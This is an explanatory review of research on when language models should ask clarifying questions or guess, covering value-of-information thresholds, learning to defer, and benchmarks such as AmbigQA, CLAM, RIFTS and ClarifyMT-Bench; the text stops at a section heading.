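# Teaching language models when to ask a clarifying question and when to guess

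## When a question is worth asking

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks its user before answering, to learn what the user wants. People often send chatbots and coding assistants short, incomplete requests, and the model can usually fill the gaps from context. When it can't, it must choose between asking and guessing. Research on clarifying questions covers how a model should make that choice and how developers can train it to choose well.

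*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example query "how many national basketball championships does Louisville have?", which doesn't specify the men's or women's team. A model can guess that the user means the men's team, cover both teams in one reply (a multi-answer), ask which team the user means, or decline to answer. A right guess has no downside for the user, but a wrong one may go unnoticed because the number alone doesn't show which team it is for. A multi-answer is safe and a little longer, which hardly matters on a desktop screen but matters a good deal when a voice assistant reads it to someone driving. Asking adds a turn to the conversation. Declining leaves the user without an answer, so it makes sense mainly when the model has no good answer under any reading.

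The Louisville query is ambiguous because it has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers. An underspecified request leaves out details that the result depends on. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Book a flight to London", which has one plain meaning but omits the budget, the departure time and the user's tolerance for layovers. Ambiguity and underspecification overlap, and the reasoning about whether to ask is the same for both, because the user has information that the model lacks.

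### Handing back one decision

Asking is a form of deferral, which means passing a decision to someone else. Work on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, made this idea precise. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) studied a classifier that can either make a prediction or pass the case to an outside decision-maker, such as a doctor or judge. They called the problem of training such a classifier "learning to defer".

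An older approach, rejection learning, charges the classifier a fixed penalty for every pass, so it passes whenever its own prediction looks shaky enough. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the error that the decision-maker would make on that particular case. Write $s=1$ if the classifier passes and $s=0$ if it predicts. The loss on one case is then

$$(1-s)\cdot \text{(classifier's error)} + s\cdot \text{(decision-maker's error)}$$

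and training looks for the classifier and the passing rule that together make the total as small as possible. Their example is a classifier that detects skin cancer and does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning it would pass those cases to the doctor. But suppose the doctor is even worse at spotting them. The patient is then better off with the classifier's shaky prediction. The two approaches coincide, as Madras and colleagues proved, when the decision-maker's error is the same on every case.

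In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier to make predictions and a "rejector" to decide whether the classifier or an expert should make each one. The expert can also be another model. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior language model can hand over to a stronger one, even partway through writing its answer.

Asking the user differs from all of these arrangements. The doctor can make the diagnosis, but the Louisville user can't supply the number of championships and knows only which team they meant. So the model leaves the choice of meaning to the user and then does the task itself. It can also ask another question, whereas the classifier passes a case on only once. Asking also gives work to the person the system is supposed to help, while learning to defer typically brings in a third party whose job is to decide.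 The burden of a question therefore needs more attention here than the burden of a pass usually gets.

As in the melanoma case, though, low confidence alone is a poor reason to hand over a decision. It also matters whether the other person can decide any better, and users can't always say what they want or understand what the model is asking.

### The value of an answer

A question is worth asking when the expected improvement in what the model does next outweighs the trouble of answering. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information. Dong and colleagues, who formulate the concept for language models, trace it to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966.

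Let $\theta$ be what the user actually wants, and let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the model gives to each possibility. $U(\theta,a)$ measures how good an action $a$ is for a user who wants $\theta$. A model that acts at once should take the action with the highest expected utility, and the value of doing so is

$$V(b)=\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

Suppose the model asks a question $q$ instead. Each possible reply $y$ has some probability $p(y\mid q,b)$, and each would change the model's probabilities from $b$ to an updated set $b_y$. The model would then take the best action in the light of that reply. Averaging over the replies and subtracting the value of acting at once gives the value of information:

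$$\text{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)\;-\;V(b)$$

The final step is to subtract a penalty $c$ for the time, effort or annoyance the question causes the user. The model asks the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero, and otherwise it acts without asking.

The formula has no separate term for doubt. If Louisville's men's and women's teams had won the same number of titles, asking which one the user meant would be worth nothing, however unsure the model was, because no reply could change the answer.

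The formula does account for stakes, through $U$. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in two versions. Naming the right animal out of 100 earned 1 point, and naming the right disease out of 15 earned 10, so the same amount of doubt justified more questions about the patient than about the animal. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, a model that followed the formula scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best rule of the type "ask until confidence passes a threshold", which the researchers had to tune by hand. Across all their tasks and question penalties, which included flight recommendations and online shopping, the formula matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its weak point is that the language model itself estimates both what the user might want and how the user might reply, so any errors in those probabilities carry over into the computed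 value of a question. The model could also ask only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which kept the list of possible replies short.

Software used this principle long before language models did. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that read the email on the user's screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The paper listed twelve principles for interfaces in which person and program share the initiative. The second is to take account of uncertainty about the user's goals. The fifth is to use dialogue to resolve the key uncertainties, while considering the risk of bothering the user needlessly. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited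 Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) still cites these two as a starting point.

Horvitz's argument is easiest to follow as a graph. Put the probability $p$ that the user wants the service on the horizontal axis and expected utility on the vertical. Each option is a straight line. Acting is best of all when the user does want the service and worst of all when the user doesn't. Asking first does slightly worse than acting in the good case and much better in the bad one. Doing nothing wins when $p$ is low, acting wins when it is high, and asking wins, if at all, in a band between. At the upper edge of the band asking and acting are equally good, and setting the two lines equal gives

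$$p^*=\frac{\text{what asking saves if action is unwanted}}{\text{what asking saves if action is unwanted}+\text{what asking wastes if action is wanted}}$$

The range of probabilities in which asking is best depends on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone deep in another task, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants one before opening it. If questions are annoying enough, the range disappears, because at every probability either acting or doing nothing has a higher expected utility than asking. Only the user knows how much a question bothers them, and one solution is to let them set both ends of the range, as LookOut did.

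### A worked threshold

In the Louisville example, suppose a right answer is worth 100 to the user, a wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question subtracts 20. The model can guess the more likely reading or ask. The table gives the expected value of each choice, first for a question that always leads to the right answer and then for one that does so only 85% of the time.

| Probability of the likelier reading | Guess | Ask (always works) | Ask (works 85% of the time) |
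|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 80 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 80 | 65 |

When the likelier reading has a probability of 0.7, asking scores higher than guessing, 80 to 70. At 0.9, guessing scores higher, 90 to 80, even though the query still has two readings. With the less reliable question, asking scores 85 − 20 = 65, which is worse than guessing at 0.7 but better than guessing at 0.6.

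In general, let $R$ be the worth of a right answer, $p$ the probability that a guess is right, and $r$ the probability that asking ends in a right answer. Guessing earns $pR$ and asking earns $rR-c$, so asking is better when

$$p<r-\frac{c}{R}$$

With the numbers above the threshold is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the perfect question and 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65 for the imperfect one. (Horvitz's formula gives the same 0.8. The perfect question earns 80 under either reading. Compared with guessing, it saves 80 when the guess is wrong and wastes 20 when the guess is right, and 80/(80+20) = 0.8.)

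The calculation so far assumes that a wrong answer does no harm beyond losing the benefit of a right one, which is roughly true for sports trivia. If a wrong answer also does harm $L$, asking is worthwhile when $p<r-c/(R+L)$. This threshold rises with $L$, so the model should be surer of its guess when a wrong one would do more damage. For the perfect question, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9 when $L$ is 100.

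If we subtract 5 points for making the user read about both teams, a multi-answer scores 95, higher than every entry in the table. It loses its advantage as the number of interpretations grows, or when each one takes substantial work. For example, a coding agent can't sensibly build four versions of a program so that the user can keep one.

*Under-asking* is answering directly when the expected gain from a question outweighs the burden on the user, such as guessing at 0.7 when the perfect question is available. *Over-asking* is asking when the gain is smaller than the burden, such as asking the same question at 0.9. Each mistake wastes 10 points in the example. Both depend on the user, so if a question is a 40-point burden for someone in a hurry, the threshold drops to 0.6 and asking at 0.7 becomes over-asking. They also depend on the model's estimates. A model that assigns 0.9 to a reading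 that should get 0.7 will under-ask even if it applies the rule perfectly. How often a model asks is therefore not enough to establish whether it under-asks, though the rates are low enough to raise the suspicion. Su and Cardie found in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) that models seldom ask even about queries they can identify as ambiguous.

### When, what, and what then

In the threshold, $r$ depends on several abilities. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) divides them into three subtasks: deciding when to ask, deciding what to ask, and using the reply to produce the right output. The 2025 version illustrates them with the query "Who won the US Open?" A model that answers immediately names Novak Djokovic. A model that asks which event the user means, and is told "women's singles", can name Coco Gauff. If the model asks the wrong question or can't use the reply, the user's effort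 in replying is wasted.

Zhang and Choi look for cases where the model's guess is wrong and the user's reply would correct it, rather than having the model ask about every query flagged as ambiguous. Many ambiguous sentences have one dominant reading. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but almost never does. Finding the cases where a reply would help requires separating two sources of error. The model may be unsure what the user means, or it may lack the knowledge to answer whatever the user means, and a question helps only in the first case.

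To extend the example, suppose the reply always settles the reading, but the model then gives the right answer only with probability $k$, whichever reading it is. Guessing earns $pkR$ and asking earns $kR-c$, so asking is better only when $p$ is below $1-c/(kR)$. This threshold falls from 0.8 for a model that always knows the answer to 0.6 for one that knows it half the time. At $k=0.2$ it reaches zero, so asking is never better than guessing.

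*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model decide whether to ask by counting the valid answers it can give itself. It should abstain if it has none, answer if it has one, and ask if it has two or more. For example, if a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that can answer for both films should ask which one the user means, while a model that can answer for only one should give that answer. To estimate the count, the model lists candidate answers, writes a clarified version of the query for each, and answers each clarified version several times. The method counts only the candidates that the model reliably returns to. Acting on this count generally led to better decisions than stating the rule in the prompt, which brought little consistent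 improvement.

The rule is sensible but cruder than the threshold in two ways. First, it treats all readings as equally likely, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that could answer for both Bostons would ask whether the user meant the one in Georgia. Second, a model that can answer for only one film gives that answer, even if the user may have meant the other. Whether it should do so depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose the two films are equally likely, and the model can answer only for the 2016 one but can recognise that there are two. Guessing scores 50 if a wrong answer is harmless. Asking, and then admitting ignorance if the user means the 1967 film, scores 50 − 20 = 30. If a wrong answer does more than 40 points of harm, asking scores higher, because the model can use the user's reply to avoid giving one.

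Before large language models, Rao and Daumé (2018) treated the choice of question as a ranking problem in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*. Their data came from StackExchange, a network of help forums where people routinely ask for missing details before offering a solution. In their example, someone wants help with environment variables on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking for the make of the wifi card is a poor one because the answer won't help. Asking whether the person runs one exact release, kernel and processor type is also poor, because the helper would learn little from the likely replies, "no" and "I don't know".

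They score a question $q$ about a post $p$ by its expected value:

$$\text{EVPI}(q\mid p)=\sum_a P(a\mid p,q)\,U(p+a)$$

Here $a$ runs over possible answers, $P$ is the probability of getting each one, and $U$ is how useful the post would be with that answer added. (EVPI stands for "expected value of perfect information".) This score omits two terms from the value-of-information formula, the value of acting at once and the cost. Omitting them doesn't affect the ranking if each is the same for every candidate question, but without them the score can't show whether even the best question is worth asking.

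Rao and Daumé trained neural networks to estimate both quantities from 77,097 posts, each paired with a question someone had asked and the answer. For each of 500 posts, two experts then judged ten candidate questions. At least one expert had called the network's top-ranked question the best in 27.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a similar network without the expected-value structure and 17.5% for random choice. This modest gain shrank when the researchers removed the originally asked question from the candidates, and the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant. The experts rarely agreed on a single best question but agreed fairly well on which ones were acceptable, so a model probably doesn't need to find the best question as long as it avoids unhelpful ones.

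Zhang and Choi measured how much a good clarifying question improves a model's answers. They had one language model write questions and replies with access to every possible reading of the query, which no deployed system has, and gave these exchanges to other models. On factual queries with realistically sampled intentions, GPT-3 went from 51.8% right without clarification to 61.8% with it. When every reading counted equally, it went from 22.7% to 40.8%. GPT-3 is several generations old and current models would score higher in both settings, but the pattern is still informative. Guessing did far better on realistic intentions because users usually mean the most common reading. Many answers stayed wrong even after a good clarification because the model lacked the fact.

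With the worked example's penalty of 20 points per question, asking GPT-3's users about every query would have been a mistake, because the gain was only 10 points per query. Asking is worthwhile only if the model can pick out the queries where it helps, and the models of that time could barely do this. The best-known method from the paper has the model write a question, simulate ten replies to it, and measure how much the replies disagree. Its score for telling helpful questions from useless ones ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 across tasks and models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reply can even make the model's output worse. On a translation task, one small model, LLaMA-2 7B Chat, fell from 50.0% to 43.2% when it received clarifications, which Zhang and Choi attributed to its weak command of languages other than English.

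### More than one question

Real conversations can involve several questions, so a model needs a clarification policy, which is an explicit or learned rule for when to ask, what to ask and when to stop. The obvious policy is to apply the threshold again at every turn and consider only the next question, as Dong and colleagues' method does. This can go wrong. Suppose a request leaves out three independent details, each with two equally likely values, and the result is worth 100 only if all three are right. Guessing has an expected value of 12.5. Asking one question doubles the chance of success to a quarter, but after subtracting 20 for the question, the expected value is 25 − 20 = 5. This is worse than guessing, so a model that looks one step ahead never asks. Yet asking all three questions gives 100 − 60 = 40. An early question can therefore be worth asking because it makes later ones useful.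 Pranav M R and colleagues take this point from earlier work on eliciting preferences, and it is one reason they and others train models on whole conversations.

Such training needs more conversations than people would sit through, so researchers use a simulated user, a language model that is given the true intent ("the women's team") and plays the user, with instructions not to reveal the intent unprompted. Since the true intent is on record, a program can score each complete simulated conversation, called a rollout, by whether the final answer fits that intent. But simulated users always know what they want, and unless the designer arranges otherwise, they answer every question promptly and never lose patience. This raises $r$ and lowers $c$ in the threshold, so a model trained on them may learn to ask more questions than real people would like.

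Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same message, one labelled better and the other worse, and adjusts the model to produce replies like the better one more often. If the labeller, which may be a person or a program, sees only these replies, a clarifying question can look unhelpful next to a fluent answer, because the question helps only after the user responds. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, addressed this by simulating the next turn of the conversation before labelling the pair.

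Reinforcement learning does not need pairs. The model produces many rollouts, each receives a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring ones more likely. The designer has to specify what the reward measures, including the penalty $c$ for asking a question. Rewarding only correct answers sets $c$ to zero, while Berant and colleagues subtract an explicit penalty for every question.

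## Tests of whether models ask about ambiguous questions

To measure how often a model already asks for clarification before training it to ask, researchers usually give it questions that people have sorted into ambiguous and clear ones. Many of these questions come from one dataset. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. One person had asked when *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. The ambiguity becomes apparent only on reading that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

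More than half of the questions in the development and test portions had several answers. Among 100 sampled items, the most common problem was an unclear event (39%), such as whether "get married" meant a television couple's informal wedding or their legal one. Others were unclear about what to count (27%) or used a name that several people or things share (23%). The different readings were hard to find, and two workers answering the same question separately reached an agreement score of only 60.8 out of 100. A third worker then merged or corrected their answers.

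Min and colleagues asked models to give several answers to an ambiguous question, each with a reworded question showing which reading it answered. They didn't intend models to ask for clarification, but later researchers used the same questions to test whether models would.

### Judging and asking

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, and gave them to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese Qwen family. They first had each model answer the questions and scored its accuracy. In a separate run, they told each model to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5-nano, read the replies from the first run and marked whether each contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The table shows six of the ten models, working without documents to consult.

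| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

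GPT-4.1 judged three quarters of the 575 ambiguous questions to be ambiguous but asked for clarification on two. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing". Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the questions. The Claude models asked most often, but none did so on more than about 5% of the questions.

The models recognize ambiguity less well than the first column suggests, because most of them also judged many clear questions to be ambiguous. The average of each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones was between 51% and 62%, and random guessing would give 50%. If GPT-4.1 asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would do so for about half of the clear questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet have some ability to distinguish the two classes but make almost no use of it when answering, while Qwen2.5-14B can hardly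 distinguish them. Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so as often for clear questions as for ambiguous ones, so its higher rate doesn't indicate better judgment.

The judge model was also unreliable. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none. By those figures, at least 99.2% of the replies were plain answers, but the judge put only 91.7% in that category. With inconsistencies this large, a difference of a point or two between models means little, though they can't explain a 75-point gap between judging and asking.

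Most of the ten models date from 2023 and 2024, but GPT-4.1 and its smaller version date from 2025. (The text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, but one appendix table lists the 4.5 versions, so the Claude figures may come from newer models.) There seems to be no published rerun on 2026 models, and the closest evidence comes from other kinds of test. Tang and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to list every plausible answer to 100 carefully checked questions, nearly all from AmbigQA. On average, 79% of the answers it listed were valid, and the lists included 69% of the valid answers it could give when the question was clear. A strong recent model can therefore find many of the readings on request, but Tang and colleagues didn't measure how often it asks for clarification unprompted. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested AI agents on office tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification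 in 23 of 100 sessions and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

### The effect of retrieved documents

Many assistants search for documents and read them before answering. Su and Cardie imitated this by adding Wikipedia passages to the prompt, and eight of the ten models then asked for clarification on fewer of the ambiguous questions. Claude Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 1.9% to 1.0%. The other two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, had asked about almost none without the passages, and their rates didn't change.

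Su and Cardie's explanation is that passages make the question seem answerable, so the model gives whatever looks like an answer in the prompt, even if the passage covers only one reading. The judging results partly fit this. With passages, GPT-4o judged fewer ambiguous questions to be ambiguous (62.4%, down from 80.3%), although it had more material to help it notice the other readings. It also judged fewer clear questions to be ambiguous, as one would expect if passages made every question look clear. Six of the ten models moved this way on both classes, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo moved the opposite way on both, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

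Some of the drop is an improvement, because asking about clear questions wastes the user's time. Claude Haiku's rate of doing so fell from 5.4% to 0.5%. On ambiguous questions, though, documents should make a model ask more. A passage can supply a missing fact but usually can't show which reading the user had in mind. Passages also help the model answer once the user has replied. When questions were rewritten to spell out a single reading, Qwen2.5-14B answered 28.3% correctly without passages and 42.7% with them.

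In the previous section's threshold, $1-c/(kR)$, $k$ is the chance of a right answer once the reading is known. If asking loses 20 points and a right answer earns 100, giving Qwen2.5-14B passages raises the threshold from 0.29 to 0.53. When a question has two readings, the likelier one has a probability of at least 0.5, so the model should never ask without passages, and with them it should ask when the readings are nearly even. Instead, its asking rate halved when it was given passages.

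### From a low rate to under-asking

A low asking rate doesn't prove that a model asks too rarely, because guessing is sometimes the better choice under the same threshold. GPT-4.1 answered 55.0% of the rewritten questions correctly without passages, which is roughly the best it could do after a perfect clarifying question, so its threshold is about 0.64. If two readings are equally likely, guessing scores 27.5 points and asking scores 35, so it should ask. If one reading has a probability of 0.7, guessing scores 38.5 and asking scores 35, so it should guess. AmbigQA doesn't record how likely each reading is, so its labels don't show how many of the 575 questions fall on each side of the threshold.

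Many ambiguous questions probably have a dominant reading, since guessing did far better in Zhang and Choi's experiment when the intentions were realistic. Some designers of newer tests remove them. For their multi-turn benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if no single reading overwhelmingly dominated and a clarification would change the answer. These and their other filters removed a third of the questions from their largest source.

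Some AmbigQA labels are wrong. Tang and colleagues point to "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", which has one answer at any given time. It counts as ambiguous because the annotators listed versions from several years. Min and colleagues had told workers to rewrite date-dependent questions to cover up to three recent events, and about 13% of the sampled items were of this kind. Someone who asks when the new season of *Family Guy* comes out doesn't need to be asked which of the last three seasons they mean.

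The test's set-up also favours answering. Su and Cardie told the models to answer each question directly, and there was no user to reply to a clarifying question. The models may behave differently in an open conversation, but it is unclear how much the instruction matters. An appendix table gives accuracy for runs with a setting called "refuse if ambiguous", which the paper doesn't explain. If this setting told models to refuse ambiguous questions, GPT-4.1 mostly kept answering them, since its accuracy on them barely changed, from 53.2% to 52.0%.

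For these reasons, we can't say how much the models under-ask on AmbigQA. But GPT-4.1's rate would be right if only about two of the 575 questions were worth a clarifying question, which is hard to believe even if many of them have a dominant reading or a bad label.

### Questions too incomplete to guess

*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) tested a clearer case by removing a key word or phrase from 200 trivia questions to make them ambiguous. "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" "She" could be almost anyone, so a guess will nearly always be wrong. The model, a version of GPT-3, still almost never asked for clarification. Prompting it to do so if the question was ambiguous or imprecise made only a small difference.

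CLAM, short for "clarify if ambiguous", first prompts the model with a few questions labelled ambiguous or clear, followed by the new question, and measures the probability that the model would label the new one ambiguous. If the probability is low, the model answers. Otherwise, CLAM adds a line introducing a clarifying question, and the model writes the question. A simulated user with access to the original question replies, and the model answers using the whole exchange.

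Kuhn and colleagues tested this on the 200 incomplete questions and their 200 complete originals. A right answer counted as 1, or as 0.8 if the model had asked for clarification when the question was already clear. The model scored 34% by default, 48% when it asked every time, and 54% with CLAM. This scoring doesn't penalize useful clarifying questions, which favors both methods that ask. Deducting 20 points for every clarifying question would lower CLAM's average by roughly 10 points, because half of the test questions are ambiguous, and CLAM would still beat the default by about 10.

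By default the model clearly asked too few clarifying questions, though it could already detect ambiguity when a prompt tested for it. Kuhn and colleagues noted this gap between detecting and asking four years before Su and Cardie measured it on AmbigQA. Kuhn and colleagues guessed that the gap arose because the training data contained few conversations with clarifying questions, while Su and Cardie suspect it comes from training that rewards answers people rate as helpful. The model may not detect ambiguity as well in ordinary queries. A pronoun that refers to nothing is easy to spot, but the ambiguities in AmbigQA are often subtle, which is partly why Kuhn and colleagues avoided it.

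### Asking in the right places

A model can ask often and still ask about the wrong things. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, checked this with a game in which the right answer is always known. The model sees three grids of nine coloured squares and a person's description of one of them, such as "Bottom left is bright pink", and must pick the grid the person meant. The researchers first had each model choose five times per round and took the share of matching choices as its confidence. They then ran the rounds again and told the models to ask a question when uncertain, so the asking rates, unlike Su and Cardie's, don't show how often models ask by default.

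GPT-5-mini asked on 13% of items, more often when the grids looked alike (17%) than when they were easy to tell apart (6%). Its original guesses had been right 91% of the time overall but only 71% on the items it asked about. On those items, a question that always led to the right answer would raise accuracy by 29 points, which would outweigh the user's effort in answering if that effort is counted as 20 points.

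Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked on 24% of items, but it was much worse at asking when it needed to. Its guesses had been right on 78% of the items it asked about, compared with 77% overall. On the full set of games, which was too expensive to run with GPT-5-mini, the figures were 63% and 71%, so it did ask somewhat more often on items it had guessed wrong. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B guessed right only about half the time and almost never asked.

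One of the researchers read all 116 questions from the 72B model and found only 42% relevant to the task. Many of the rest were generic, such as which grid the speaker meant. She answered the relevant ones and, for the others, gave a clearer description of the grid. Accuracy on these items fell from 77.6% to 74.1%, a difference of four items, while the model's confidence rose slightly. The questions brought no gain even though a cooperative expert answered them. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models trained to choose between asking and answering. They made the right choice on about three quarters of ambiguous questions but reached the right answer on only about a fifth.

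The Qwen models were about 90% confident nearly everywhere, even where they were often wrong. This is a problem for any method that has a model ask when its answers vary. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), standard uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the model got wrong. A model that settles on one reading gives the same answer every time, so it looks certain. Having models state their uncertainty in words worked better for some of them, which fits with Su and Cardie's finding that ambiguity shows up more when the model is asked about it.

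### How often people ask

People don't ask for clarification very often either, so a rate of 1% or 5% may not be as low as it sounds. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations in which one person had the role of an expert, and had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next message at each point. "Grounding" is the linguists' term for what people do to make sure they understand each other. Human teachers of English asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, emotional supporters in 3.1% and people soliciting donations in 0.3%. GPT-3.5 asked in 0.6% of its messages in the lessons and never in the other two settings.

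These figures leave out follow-up questions, which ask for more information without signalling a possible misunderstanding. Human emotional supporters asked follow-up questions in 28% of messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%, and some of these would count as clarifying questions in the sense used here. When the researchers added an instruction to ask when necessary, GPT-3.5 asked for clarification in 1.2% of the support messages, but its requests coincided with the human's no more often than chance.

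In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat and found that the assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. The paper's headline finding, that language models are three times less likely than humans to do this, compares the assistants with their own users, who asked in 6% of turns. In a set of conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also asked in 2% of turns, so the assistants asked about as often as a human in the same role.

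Users did, however, correct language models more often than human assistants, in 18% of their turns compared with 3%. This is better evidence of under-asking than the asking rate, because a correction often means that the assistant guessed wrong. It isn't proof, since the tasks in the two sets differed and a user may correct a poor answer to a clear request. Correcting a guess can also be less work for the user than answering a question. Someone who asks for a story may find it easier to object to a draft than to describe the story in advance.

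Shaikh and colleagues turned the logs into a test called RIFTS, with 1,740 opening requests from real users. They trained a small model to predict from the request alone whether the user would later correct the assistant, clarify or follow up, and kept the requests it predicted correctly. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a suitable question on about 2% of the requests that called for one. On requests that needed no question, they correctly asked nothing 96% of the time. A question would have helped little with some of the requests, such as one for a football prediction that needed current information. But others, such as a block of code with no instructions, gave the models little basis for a guess.

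The researchers then used the predictor to decide when to add an instruction to ask, so the model only had to write the question. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest openly available model in the test, scored 54% overall, while the seven unaided models averaged 23%. A plain instruction to ask, without a predictor, had done little for the GPT-3 model in the CLAM experiment and had made GPT-3.5 ask in the wrong places.

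## Benchmarks of longer conversations

A test that ends with the model's first reply can't measure whether the model stops asking questions at the right time. In a longer conversation, the model has to decide whether to ask after every user message, and each time it may under-ask or over-ask. Two benchmarks can detect both mistakes. One marks each decision right or wrong, and the other scores the conversation as a whole.

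### Six kinds of user

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 short dialogues, made by continuing each of 1,020 ambiguous requests in six ways. Language models wrote most of the requests. Its five types of ambiguity include four that describe the opening request and a fifth that arises later, from the user's replies.

| Type | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | The words or the grammar | "Please tell me about the seal." |
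| Intent | The goal or scope of the task | "Help me write a report." |
| Contextual | Which person, place or time | "Tell me how to reach London." |
| Epistemic | What the user takes for granted or values | "Recommend a good movie." |
| Interactional | The user's reply itself | "Sort of, I guess." |

The six continuations differ in how the user responds to a clarifying question. Suppose someone has asked for a three-day trip plan and the assistant has asked about the destination, dates and budget. The table shows how each persona might reply, what the model should do next, and how often ten models did it.

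| Persona | Reply | Correct next step | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Kyoto, with dates, a budget and an interest in temples | Answer | 65.8% | 36.8–96.6% |
| Vague | Somewhere in Japan in early spring | Ask | 77.3% | 36.5–95.5% |
| Off-focus | Is Japan safe right now? | Ask | 83.5% | 60.3–96.1% |
| Contradictory | Keep it cheap; no, make it fancy | Ask | 78.9% | 42.4–97.4% |
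| Factually wrong | Kyoto, near the Eiffel Tower | Ask | 73.3% | 38.8–93.7% |
| Refusing | Just make the plan, anything is fine | Answer | 44.4% | 14.5–72.9% |

In principle, a model should stop asking once it has every detail it needs and none of them conflict. Listing the necessary details for each request would have been too expensive, so Luo and colleagues derived the correct decision from how they built the dialogue. The model should always ask about the opening request. It should answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after any of the other four kinds of reply.

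The prompt tells the model to choose between answering and asking, and to begin its reply with a phrase that shows which it chose. This probably explains why the models responded to 77% of the opening requests with a question, while Su and Cardie's models, which were simply told to answer, hardly ever asked one. The benchmark therefore measures how well models choose between answering and asking when the prompt tells them to make that choice.

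### Asking again after a refusal

When a user refused to clarify, the models asked another question 56% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 85.5% of the time. This is over-asking by the threshold from the first section. A user who has just declined to explain will probably decline again, so asking again leads to a right answer about as often as guessing does, and it also annoys the user. A model could instead state its assumption or cover several readings in one answer.

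Models also often asked again after a precise reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 63% of the time, though it was right more than 90% of the time with each of the four personas who needed another question. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, answered most users whatever they said, which is the main reason it was right after 96.6% of precise replies and 72.9% of refusals.

A model that always asked would be right on two thirds of these second decisions, because four of the six personas call for another question. Eight of the ten models did only a little better, scoring between 68.6% and 77.1%, and OpenAI's o3 and Qwen2.5-7B did worse. So most of the models have learned little about when to stop asking.

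Luo and colleagues also built ClarifyAgent, which splits the decision into steps and has the model guess which of the six personas it is talking to. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 71.2% to 88.4%, and its accuracy on refusals from 44.4% to 81.7%. Guessing the persona gives an advantage on this benchmark that it wouldn't give elsewhere, because here the persona determines the correct decision. But that explains only part of the gain, since Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.9% to 88.0% with the full method and still reached 81.5% without the persona step.

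### Answering too early

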